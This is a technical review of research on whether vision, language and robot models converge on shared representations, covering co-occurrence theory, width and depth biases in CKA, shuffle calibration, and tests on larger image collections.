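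The three causes lead to different forecasts. If the variety of tasks matters most, similarity should rise with the breadth of the training data, and a larger model trained on the same narrow data might gain little. If capacity matters most, similarity should rise with parameter count at a fixed amount of data and level off once models are large enough. Huh and colleagues support the causes with theory and earlier findings rather than experiments that vary one factor at a time. Their cross-modal results can't separate the causes, because in most language-model families the larger models also have lower loss.

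### The co-occurrence argument

Huh and colleagues also describe mathematically what models could be converging to. They imagine a world made up of a sequence of separate events. Let $P_{\text{co}}(a,b)$ be the probability that two events drawn from the same short stretch of the sequence are $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ be the overall probability of $a$.

A contrastive learner is a model trained to distinguish pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. If a share $p$ of its training pairs occurred together, the odds that a given pair did so are

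$$\frac{p\,P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)\,P(b)} .$$

The best possible learner outputs the logarithm of these odds, which is

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + \log\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of $a$ and $b$, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The second term is the same for every pair. If the learner computes its output as the dot product of two activations, the similarity between any two activations equals their PMI plus a constant.

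Suppose one learner sees only images of the events and another sees only sentences about them. If each event has exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share either, the probabilities are the same for the images as for the sentences. Both learners therefore learn the same table of PMI values, and their representations have the same geometry.

The one-to-one match is essential, as a made-up example shows. Let rain and hail each have probability 0.1 and umbrellas 0.05. Umbrellas occur with rain with probability 0.04 and with hail with probability 0.005. The PMI of rain and umbrellas is $\log(0.04/0.005) = \log 8 = 2.08$, and that of hail and umbrellas is $\log 1 = 0$. An image learner would place umbrellas near rain but not near hail. If writers call both rain and hail "bad weather", the text contains a single event with probability 0.2, which occurs with umbrellas with probability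 0.045, so its PMI with umbrellas is $\log(0.045/0.01) = 1.50$. The text learner can't recover the difference between rain and hail, however large it becomes.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and captions break this condition, and suggest that the information the two inputs share then limits similarity. To test this, they had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Longer captions produced higher similarity with vision models, which supports the view that captions with little detail cause part of the gap between 0.16 and 1.

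Activations also may not be able to reproduce the PMI table exactly. The paper proves that they can in a world where no two different events occur together more often than chance, but in the real world some do, such as rain and umbrellas. This condition is only sufficient, so the proof doesn't rule out an exact match in other worlds, and Huh and colleagues expect that the condition could be relaxed. They also argue that convergence doesn't require an exact match.

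The argument also applies most directly to contrastive learners, whereas the language models in the experiment learned to predict the next token. Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that predictive models learn similar statistics, and they add a small test with colours. They calculated which pixel colours tend to occur close together in small photographs, and took the distances between 20 colour words from two language models. Both methods gave a layout of colours close to the one based on human perception. They compared the layouts only by eye, but the test shows that text and images can contain matching statistics about a simple property.

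If the argument holds, "a statistical model of reality" may mean only a table of which things occur together, which is close to what static word vectors record. Two models could agree perfectly on such a table and still differ in how well they reason or plan. The argument also describes only an endpoint, with no rate at which models approach it, so a forecaster can't use it to choose a curve for extrapolation.

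Huh and colleagues list further limits. Some content has no counterpart in the other medium, such as the experience of a total solar eclipse or the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Systems built for a narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Models may also become more similar because researchers favour the same designs and hardware, or because they want systems that reason like people.

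### Language models compared with each other

Comparing two language models removes the problem of thin captions, because both receive the same text. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia with two families that process text differently, Mamba and RWKV-4. All three had trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, and the models ranged from 70 million to about 3 billion parameters. The researchers measured similarity by mutual kNN on 1,024 text snippets, with $k = 10$ and the best pair of layers, and found that similarity between families rose with model size. The rank correlations were 0.57, 0.87 and 0.51 for the three pairs of families, and the highest similarity scores exceeded 0.7, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

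Those correlations rest on 74 pairs drawn from far fewer models. If every model was paired with every model in the other families, the 30, 24 and 20 pairs came from only 15 models. Because the pairs share models, they are not independent, and the evidence for a trend is weaker than 74 data points would suggest.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether similar models have similar abilities. They hid 16 facts in a long text and asked each model to retrieve one exactly. At about 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia retrieved facts placed early in the text 34.5 per cent of the time, Mamba 5 per cent of the time, and RWKV-4 never. Pythia can access every earlier token, while the other two must compress the text into a fixed-size memory.

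Across the 74 pairs, those with more similar activations had larger gaps in retrieval, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Size explains part of this, since small models are less alike and mostly both fail the task, which leaves no gap. After controlling for size, the correlation was still 0.30. Retrieval is only one ability, and the test is designed to target a weakness of compressed memory. Still, the result shows that models can become more alike on average while an important difference in capability persists.

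Murphy and Brostow (2026) included larger models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They compared 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, using directions in activation space rather than the activations themselves. For each of 1,456 words, they found the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then used a version of CKA corrected for small samples to measure how similarly two models arrange these directions.

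Average similarity between families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end of the network. With shuffled words, it was 0.002. A stricter baseline is the similarity between the models' fixed output vectors, one per word, which was 0.64 before any processing by the layers. Within families, similarity near the end of the network rose by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in parameters, mainly among models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and then levelled off.

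This plateau matters for forecasting because current leading models probably have far more than 1 billion parameters. It doesn't contradict the results of Chen and colleagues, whose models are mostly near or below that size and whose score depends on close neighbours. But a measure that stops changing at 1 billion parameters can't distinguish larger models from one another, even though its score of 0.78 is well below 1.

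In the same study, Murphy and Brostow raised the average CKA for ordinary activations from 0.76 to 0.88 by cutting off extreme values at the 95th percentile, as Huh and colleagues did. That increase of 0.12 is more than twice the gain they found for a tenfold increase in model size, though they measured that gain on directions rather than activations. Scores from studies that treat extreme values differently therefore shouldn't go on one trend line.

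Models can also have a high overall similarity score but disagree about which items are close neighbours. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 language models by correlating their distances between sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 over only the closest pairs. The study measured levels of similarity rather than a trend with size. Its results are compatible with Huh and colleagues' finding that the trend is clearest among close neighbours, because agreement about those neighbours can rise steadily and still be low.

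*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and found that language models' similarity to human brain activity tends to rise with model size. But controlling for the number of dimensions weakened or reversed this trend in one study.

### World models and robots

Huh and colleagues noted that robotics had not yet shown the same convergence as vision and language. Two studies from 2026 extend the hypothesis to systems that predict or produce actions, where task success directly measures capability.

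Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained small networks to predict what a simulated environment will look like after an action. Each network took its input from a different frozen vision model. Over ten passes through the training data, they measured how similar the networks were to a reference network built on the smallest DINOv2 model. Networks built on two other vision transformers, SigLIP and MAE, grew more similar to the reference in most environments, while the one built on a ResNet stayed very different from it. With longer training, up to about 50 passes, similarity sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed level.

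Li and colleagues also used four sizes of DINOv2, but larger sizes did not consistently improve planning. In a task that involves pushing an object, the success rate was between 88 and 90 per cent for all four. In a simple maze, the smallest reached 100 per cent and the others 72 to 74 per cent. The study therefore can't show whether similarity grows with capability across sizes, and Li and colleagues describe similarity as partly independent of planning skill.

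Their stitching tests support this caution. In an environment with a wall to get around, the first three layers of the DINOv2 network followed by the last three of the SigLIP network succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 90 and 86 per cent for the original networks. The first layers of the MAE network followed by the last layers of the SigLIP network never succeeded, although the MAE network had grown more similar to the reference and succeeded 56 per cent of the time on its own.

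In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) report more promising results for robots. They compared a model's activations with recorded robot movements instead of with another model's activations. For each recorded episode, they found the episodes whose images and instructions the model represents most similarly, and the episodes in which the robot's arm followed the most similar path. Their score, which is similar to mutual kNN, is high when these two sets overlap. They then correlated this score with success at robot tasks.

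The last column gives approximate 95 per cent intervals, calculated with the standard formula from each correlation and the number of models behind it. The formula treats the models as independent.

| Type of model | Models | Correlation with task success | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action models, in simulation | 12 | 0.717 | 0.24 to 0.91 |
| Vision-language models, before robot training | 8 | 0.681 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
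| World action models, in simulation | 6 | 0.718 | −0.22 to 0.97 |
| Policies on physical robots | 5 | 0.831 | −0.19 to 0.99 |

All four correlations are high, but only the one for 12 models has a confidence interval that clearly excludes zero. Xie and colleagues report lower p-values for the smaller groups because they use one-tailed tests, which test only for a positive correlation.

The test on eight vision-language models comes closest to real forecasting, because Xie and colleagues measured similarity before any robot training and compared it with success afterwards. Scores on visual question-answering benchmarks had almost no relationship with later success for these models (−0.154), so similarity provided information that the benchmarks did not. Similarity to recorded movements may be informative because the movements are directly relevant to the task, whereas similarity to another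 general-purpose model increases with any shared structure, useful or not. Because the test covered only eight models and their outcomes were already known, the next step would be to rank new models by this score before anyone trains them to control a robot.

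## Similarity scores corrected for model width and depth

The similarity trends described so far compare small models with large ones, which usually have more and wider layers. Both differences can raise a similarity score even when two models have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured these two effects, devised a correction and applied it to Huh and colleagues' comparison of language and vision models. Brbić recalls in an article from her university, EPFL (*Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, 2026), that they started by asking why a measure should find any similarity between two random models that have never seen data.

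### Width

CKA compares two tables of similarities between inputs, and the diagonal of each table holds every input's similarity to itself. In a space with many dimensions, the activations of unrelated inputs are nearly orthogonal, so their dot products are small compared with the diagonal entries. Because the diagonal entries are then much larger than the rest, any two such tables look alike.

In the simplest case, the two models' activations for $n$ inputs are independent random draws from a standard normal distribution, with $d$ numbers per input. Let $K$ and $L$ be the tables of dot products. (Subtracting the averages changes little when $n$ is large.) Each diagonal entry is about $d$, and the square of an off-diagonal entry averages $d$. Multiplying $K$ and $L$ entry by entry and adding up the results gives about $nd^2$, because the off-diagonal products average out to zero. Doing the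 same with $K$ and itself gives about $nd^2 + n^2d$, because squares can't cancel. Therefore

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2 d} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With the 1,024 inputs that Huh and colleagues used, unrelated activations would score 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. With ten times as many inputs, the score at a width of 4,096 would fall to 0.29.

For layers of different widths, the same reasoning gives the geometric mean of the two values. A vision model with a width of 1,024 would score 0.50 against an unrelated language model of the same width, and 0.67 against an unrelated one with a width of 8,192. These scores would rise with model size and look like convergence, even if the representations were only random numbers. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) had already demonstrated the problem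 by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA depended heavily on the number of columns, while a corrected version showed no similarity at any width.

Width also inflates the score when the models do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues consider activations that share a random component, so that the true CKA is $\rho^2$. They prove that the measured score approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the value of $\rho^2$. Extending the calculation above gives approximately

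$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d + n\rho^2}{d + n}.$$

If the true value is 0.25, the measured score with 1,024 inputs is 0.625 at a width of 1,024 and 0.85 at a width of 4,096.

Real activations vary mostly along relatively few directions, unlike random numbers. The participation ratio, $\gamma = (\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, is a common measure of this spread, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. It equals $d$ when all directions vary equally and 1 when only one varies. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) uses it to calculate a different bias, which makes CKA too low when researchers record only some of a network's neurons. For the width artefact, $\gamma$ replaces $d$ in the formula. A layer with 4,096 neurons but a participation ratio of 100 would have a chance score of about 0.09 instead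 of 0.8.

The artefact is therefore smaller in trained networks than in the Gaussian example, but it still grows with width. Gröger and colleagues tested this on the last layers of two families of vision transformers, using the same 1,024 images throughout. The CKA score that unrelated activations could reach by chance rose with the combined width of the two models (r = 0.88).

### Depth

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model should match which layer of another, so researchers often compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. If the models have $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers, this is the best of $M = L_A L_B$ scores. Suppose the scores of unrelated layers vary around a mean $\mu$ with a typical spread of $\sigma$. Gröger and colleagues show that, for some constant $C$,

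$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}.$$

The second term of the bound grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of layer pairs. A 12-layer vision model and a 24-layer language model have 288 pairs, while a 40-layer and an 80-layer model have 3,200. This elevenfold increase raises the term by only 19 per cent. The real effect is probably smaller still, because neighbouring layers resemble each other and so don't provide independent chances of a high score.

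Depth matters more when combined with width. Each pair of layers has its own chance score, which depends on how spread out the activations are, and the search tends to select a pair with a high chance score. A deeper model has more pairs to search and is usually wider too.

### Why mutual kNN is nearly immune

Mutual kNN uses only the order of distances, so its chance level of $k/(n-1)$ doesn't depend on width. With $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}024$, the chance level is about 0.01.

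Searching over layers adds little to this. Gröger and colleagues give the variance of the overlap for a single input. If overlaps for different inputs were independent, that variance would give the whole score a standard deviation of about 0.001. The highest of 3,200 independent scores would be roughly three and a half standard deviations above the mean, at 0.013. Real overlaps are not independent, because some inputs are neighbours of many others, so the spread may be somewhat larger. The highest similarity between a language and a vision model in the original experiment was 0.16, far above 0.013.

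### Calibration by shuffling

The correction works for any similarity measure with a known maximum and does not require a formula for the bias. The procedure for comparing images and captions has five steps.

1. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all layers of the language model, which keeps the relationships between its layers intact.
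3. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers again and keep the highest score. Repeat with new shuffles, for example 500 times.
4. Sort the 501 scores, including the real one, and take the 476th from the bottom as the threshold $\tau$. About 95 per cent of the scores are at or below it.
5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

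The shuffled scores come from the same models and the same search over layers, so the threshold includes the effects of width and depth. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result doesn't fully remove the effect of depth. When Gröger and colleagues did this with random activations, the result still rose with the number of layers.

In the earlier example with a true CKA of 0.25, the narrower layers had a measured score of 0.625 and a chance score of 0.5, and the wider layers had a measured score of 0.85 and a chance score of 0.8. Rescaling recovers the true value in both cases, giving $(0.625 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.25$ for the narrower layers and $(0.85 - 0.8)/0.2 = 0.25$ for the wider ones. In practice the calibrated scores would be very slightly lower, because the threshold is higher than the average chance score.

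An older remedy, unbiased CKA, instead changes the formula to leave out the diagonals of the tables, which cause most of the width artefact. On simulated data it closely agrees with calibrated CKA, but it still has some bias. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that in some cases no estimator of CKA can be unbiased, because CKA combines three estimated quantities nonlinearly. The same holds for the squared Procrustes distance, another common measure.

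### The re-analysis of 204 model pairs

Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using the same kind of captioned Wikipedia images as Huh and colleagues. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's rank in language-modelling performance. They calculated Procrustes distance for only the 48 pairs that involve DINOv2 models, because it takes longer to calibrate. Procrustes distance is the distance between two sets of activations after one has been rotated to match the other as closely as possible.

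| Measure | Correlation with rank, before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After correction, the trend in mutual kNN was almost unchanged, as its low chance level would suggest, but the trends in the other three measures weakened or vanished. The results were similar when Gröger and colleagues used bits-per-byte instead of rank and when they set the threshold at 90 or 99 per cent. When they compared language models with video models, calibrated CKA again showed no trend, and mutual kNN rose with the language model's capability only for the larger video models.

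The evidence against convergence in overall layout is weaker than the evidence for convergence among neighbours. The correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and it comes from only 12 language models. If each model counts as one independent observation, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, which includes both no trend and a strong one. The result also depends on the choice of vision models. For the 48 DINOv2 pairs alone, the correlation for linear CKA falls from 0.92 to 0.31.

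All 204 pairs were more similar than chance with both linear CKA and mutual kNN, so the overall layouts are related even without a trend. However, the calibrated results cast doubt on whether this similarity increases as language models improve.

The width artefact can't explain why the correlation for unbiased CKA drops from 0.65 to −0.01, because its score for unrelated activations is close to zero at any width. The more likely cause is the way the calibration treats the maximum over layers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, and they conclude that the question of global convergence remains open.

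A calibrated maximum can hide real similarity between layers. Suppose one pair of layers has an ordinary CKA score of 0.80 and would also score 0.80 by chance, while another pair scores 0.50 but would score only 0.20 by chance. The highest real and shuffled scores are both about 0.80, so the calibrated result is about zero. But the second pair is clearly more similar than chance, and calibrating it alone would give $(0.50 - 0.20)/(1 - 0.20)$, or 0.375. A fairer procedure would first put the scores for all pairs on a common scale, then correct for choosing the highest one.

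Most of the original evidence also holds up under the re-analysis, because Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend with CKA and based their case on mutual kNN. The re-analysis mainly changes how much can be concluded from that evidence.

### Shared neighbours without shared distances

Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on a common geometry. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because two models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours. The reverse doesn't follow, because two models could both place lighthouses near other lighthouses while one places them closer to churches and the other closer to ships.

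They also argue that models don't agree on the distances between close neighbours. Their evidence comes from a version of CKA in which similarity decays with distance $r$ as $\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$. With a small $\sigma$ of 0.1, only very close inputs count as similar. The raw scores were near 1, but calibration reduced them to about zero, and the scores for most model pairs were indistinguishable from chance.

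This test may be too strict to reveal anything about distances. At $\sigma = 0.1$, two activations that are 0.5 apart have a similarity of $\exp(-12.5)$, or about 0.000004. Unless many inputs are much closer than that, almost all entries off the diagonal are close to zero in both tables, and the diagonal is the same for all models. The score would then be close to 1 with or without shuffling, even if every distance were the same in both models. With larger values of $\sigma$, calibrated similarity was above chance, though its rise with model size flattened.

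Gröger and colleagues caution that they can report whether calibrated evidence for convergence exists but can't prove or disprove convergence, because similarity has no true scale against which to check a measure. They add that their guarantee against false positives requires inputs that are interchangeable under shuffling. If a dataset contained twenty photographs of one castle, for instance, the shuffling would have to take that grouping into account.

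### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

Mutual kNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole dataset and depends on numerical similarities. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the re-analysis can't show which of these two differences matters. They separate the two with a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores exact distances.

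Their measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all inputs. Adding links from shortest to longest, and skipping any between inputs that already have a path between them, builds this tree. A tree over $n$ inputs has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. For unrelated models of any width, the expected share is $2/n$, or about 0.002 with 1,024 inputs.

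In the six-word toy example, both models' trees link cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to bicycle, bicycle to car, and car to bus. The tree score is therefore 1, although mutual kNN is 0.75. Neighbour lists can miss connections like the link between horse and bicycle, which joins the animals to the vehicles.

You et al. applied the measure to the same 204 pairs with the same calibration. Tree overlap generally rose with model size, as mutual kNN did, and the two scores ranked the pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

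The tree captures less global structure than this suggests. Barring ties, it links every input to its nearest neighbour. Two inputs can share such a link only if each is the other's nearest neighbour, so there are at least $n/2$ of these links, and they make up at least half of the tree. Part of the agreement with mutual kNN therefore follows from how the tree is constructed. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links may be short and that the tree captures only one form of global structure. A test restricted to the links between distant clusters would be more convincing.

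Their second experiment provides better evidence about distances than the narrow version of CKA does. It keeps the shared links but gives each one a weight that falls as the models disagree about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right).$$

$D_A$ and $D_B$ are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. Here $\tau$ sets the tolerance and is unrelated to the calibration threshold. The table shows the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent, followed by the average rank correlation between model size and calibrated similarity within model families.

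| Tolerance $\tau$ | Weight at a 10% difference | Language model size: kNN, tree | Vision model size: kNN, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths ignored | 1 | 0.91, 0.77 | 0.76, 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.74, 0.65 | 0.78, 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.71, 0.72 |
| 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.27, 0.35 | 0.62, 0.59 |
| 0.0001 | about 0 | 0.29, 0.13 | 0.36, −0.17 |

Lowering the tolerance necessarily reduces the scores, but it doesn't have to change how they rank the models, so the falling correlations are informative. As the tolerance drops from 1 to 0.0001, the correlation with vision model size falls from 0.78 to 0.36 for neighbour lists and from 0.85 to −0.17 for trees. You et al. found the same general pattern when they used cosine similarity instead of distance, when they adapted distances to the local shape of the data, and when they compared 143 pairs of video and language models.

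The results don't support a sharp distinction in which models share neighbours but not distances. At a tolerance of 0.1, which already penalises a 10 per cent difference heavily, similarity still rises clearly with the size of the vision model, but only weakly with the size of the language model. For neighbour lists, the average score at that tolerance is 39 per cent of the score without distances, and for trees it is 35 per cent. If every shared link had the same mismatch, these percentages would correspond to lengths that differ by about 10 per cent. This rough agreement may mean little, because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway, and the study doesn't report how well the lengths of arbitrary links would match.

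You and colleagues therefore change the wording of the Aristotelian hypothesis more than its substance. The best-supported trend concerns which items models place close together, and approximate distances may follow it to some extent. Neighbour overlap is the safer of the two kinds of measure for forecasting because its trend doesn't depend on width or depth corrections. However, all the image results come from sets of 1,024 items, in which even an item's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it.

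## Larger image collections and newer language models

The evidence that stronger language models share more neighbours with vision models comes from about a thousand captioned images and language models available in 2024. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with up to 15 million images and newer language models. In the largest collection, language and vision models still agree on broad categories but hardly ever on the closest matches. Among the newer language models, those that score higher on reasoning tests are no longer more similar to vision models.

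### Why a small collection hides disagreement

Suppose a photograph shows a car from behind and its caption names the make and model. In a small collection with only one other car, that car is probably the nearest neighbour of both the photograph and the caption. The image model and the language model then have the same nearest neighbour only because each separates cars from other things.

In a collection with thousands of cars, an image's nearest neighbour in the vision model can be another car in the same pose, while its caption's nearest neighbour in the language model can be a caption about the same make and model, whatever the pose. Both neighbours are sensible and closer than those in a smaller collection, but mutual kNN counts them as a failure to match because they no longer belong to the same image-caption pair.

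The original 1,024 Wikipedia items are a very sparse collection. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Koepke and colleagues show the ten captions that a language model places closest to "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog" (a Dutch island). Among 1,024 items, the ten include a Welsh beach, a street in Vienna and a brewpub. Among a million items, they include a beach on the same island and several other lighthouses.

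### From 1,024 images to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger collections, up to 1 million items from Wikipedia and 15 million from the web. They first removed duplicate images and captions, because duplicates would have given both models the same easy match.

When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, mutual kNN between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with $k = 10$. With $k = 1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, so in the larger collection the two models had the same nearest neighbour for about one of the 1,024 queries.

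Picking the same few items out of millions is hard, so Koepke and colleagues compared these low scores with a baseline from models that process the same kind of input. At every collection size they tested, two sizes of OpenLLaMA chose the same nearest caption for 59 to 62 per cent of queries, and two sizes of DINOv2 chose the same nearest image for 35 to 45 per cent. This baseline is high partly because the models in each pair have the same developer and much the same training. DINOv2 and CLIP, which learned in different ways, agreed less often. But as the collection grew, no score within one kind of input fell by more than half, while the score between language and vision fell about fiftyfold.

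Koepke and colleagues also tried setting $k$ to 1 per cent of the items, and agreement between language and vision then stayed about the same at every collection size instead of falling. One per cent is ten neighbours among 1,024 items, as in the original experiment, and 150,000 among 15 million. ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, has 1,000 equally common classes, so 1 per cent of its images is as many as ten whole classes contain, and two models could agree on that many neighbours without distinguishing breeds of terrier.

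The fall at small $k$ also occurred with larger versions of both models, with Gemma and Mistral as the language model, with CLIP as the vision model, and when Koepke and colleagues reselected the best layers for each collection size. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with AI-written descriptions of about 480 words raised the scores but didn't prevent the fall. The same pattern appeared when they compared text with video and with audio, in collections of up to 100,000 items.

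Relative to chance, however, agreement rises as the collection grows. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 among 1,024 items and 0.0000007 among 15 million. The measured scores are therefore about 14 times chance in the small collection and 12,000 times chance in the large one. (The paper gives a figure of about 800 times for 15 million items, but that matches the chance level for one million.)

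One way to interpret these scores is to suppose that both models narrow the collection down to the same pool of $m$ items and then each pick ten of them at random. On average, they would share a fraction $10/m$ of their picks. A score of 0.135 then corresponds to a pool of 74 items out of 1,024, or 7 per cent of the collection, and a score of 0.008 to a pool of 1,250 out of 15 million, or 0.008 per cent. By this estimate, the two models share much finer structure than agreement on the nearest 1 per cent would suggest, but they are still far from agreeing on individual images.

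That estimate is probably too favourable. A score of 0.008 means one shared neighbour for every 12 or 13 queries, and a few easy matches could produce it. When Koepke and colleagues examined example matches in the two largest collections, most were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. They also argue that the multiple of chance is the wrong measure, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. This is a fair objection to the claim that the representations are already the same, but whether they are becoming more alike depends on the trend in scores rather than their level.

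### Stronger language models at two levels of detail

Among 1,024 items with $k = 10$, stronger language models shared more neighbours with DINOv2, as Huh and colleagues had found. The trend disappeared when the collection grew to one million items and $k$ stayed at 10. When $k$ was raised to 10,000, or 1 per cent of the million items, the trend returned and closely resembled the original. Koepke and colleagues conclude that stronger language models agree better with vision models only at the coarse level.

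The lack of a trend at $k = 10$ is weaker evidence than the trend at $k = 10{,}000$, because scores close to zero leave little room for differences between models. With 1,024 queries and ten neighbours each, a score of 0.01 means about 100 shared neighbours, and chance typically changes a count of that size by about 10. The experiment therefore rules out a large gain in fine-grained agreement but could miss a small one. Using more queries would reduce this uncertainty.

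Mutual kNN can also fall when the models' shared structure has not changed. Koepke and colleagues showed this with a dataset of up to 12 AI-generated images per caption. As they added images, the score at $k = 10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012, because an image's nearest neighbours became mostly other images of the same caption, while a caption's nearest neighbours had to be different captions. CKA on the same activations stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. Adding captions to each image had a similar effect.

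They treat this result as a limitation of the measure rather than as evidence against convergence. A similar problem may explain part of the fall in the large collections, since many pictures fit almost the same caption. Before they removed duplicates, "Town hall" was the caption of 2,361 Wikipedia images. Removing exact duplicates still leaves captions that differ only slightly, and a language model has little basis for choosing among them.

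### Coarse and fine agreement on ImageNet

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet to find out what the models do share, because its class labels separate broad differences from fine ones. They used an AI model to write captions of several lengths for each image. They measured agreement with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which lists the distances between all pairs of items in each model and rank-correlates the two lists. RSA and CKA stayed stable as the number of images per class grew, unlike mutual kNN at a fixed $k$.

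The gap between language and vision models depends on the similarity measure. Agreement between a language model and a vision model reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two vision models with CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent with RSA. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words.

The measures differ because CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three largest principal components of each model, the RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. Adding the remaining components lowered it to 0.55, while CKA fell by only 0.01. The same three components accounted for 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. Three components can represent only a few broad contrasts, perhaps between animals and manufactured objects.

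The remaining components also contain some structure. In each model, distances based on three components correlated at only about 0.7 with the model's full set of distances, and adding more components increased the correlation. Two vision models or two language models also continued to agree closely with more components. The finer structure is therefore consistent within each kind of model but differs between the two kinds. The peak at three components appeared in 23 of 24 tests across twelve language models.

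The comparison by class fits this account less well. Koepke and colleagues state that the gap is largest for the finest distinctions. Within single classes, agreement between language and vision models reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models. For the average positions of whole classes, the RSA score was 0.79, or 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to the agreement between vision models, language models therefore match vision models about as well within classes as between them. The percentages also depend on which vision models serve as the baseline. Two sizes of one vision model have an RSA score of about 0.95, but DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 score only about 0.82. Measured against the DINOv2 and DINOv3 pair, the score of 0.55 would be about 67 per cent of the baseline.

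Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can cite the substantial agreement between vision models trained without text and language models trained without images. This agreement is far above chance and grows with richer captions, and at the coarse level it rises with language-model strength even among a million images. Critics can reply that a shared model of reality should include the details, and that both kinds of model represent those details reliably but arrange them differently. If missing information in the captions were the whole explanation, descriptions of several hundred words should have closed more of the gap.

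The critics have the stronger argument that today's representations are not the same. The evidence for coarse convergence still holds, but it supports only a modest claim, since we would expect any model that learns from human-made pictures or text to separate animals from vehicles.

### What counts as local

Gröger and colleagues, who proposed that models converge only on local neighbourhoods, also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues consider this coarse, because ten items are about 1 per cent of the collection. They interpret the "local" agreement that survived null calibration and the "global" agreement that vanished as reflecting the same broad overlap.

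The two groups use "local" differently. Gröger and colleagues call a measure local if it considers only each item's nearest neighbours in the collection, however far away they are. Koepke and colleagues call neighbours local only if they are very similar to the item, which requires a dense collection. In a small collection, Gröger and colleagues' measure depends little on how narrowly the neighbourhood is drawn. Their trend in mutual kNN was almost as strong with 100 neighbours, a tenth of all the items, as with 10.

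Koepke and colleagues seem right on this point, and the Aristotelian claim about language and vision should be qualified to say that the models converge on which items are broadly similar. But their explanation is incomplete. If mutual kNN and CKA both measured the same coarse overlap, calibration should have affected their trends in the same way, yet it barely changed one trend and halved the other. The search for the best pair of layers may partly explain this difference, since Shi and colleagues found that the trend in calibrated CKA keeps its direction at the models' middle and last layers.

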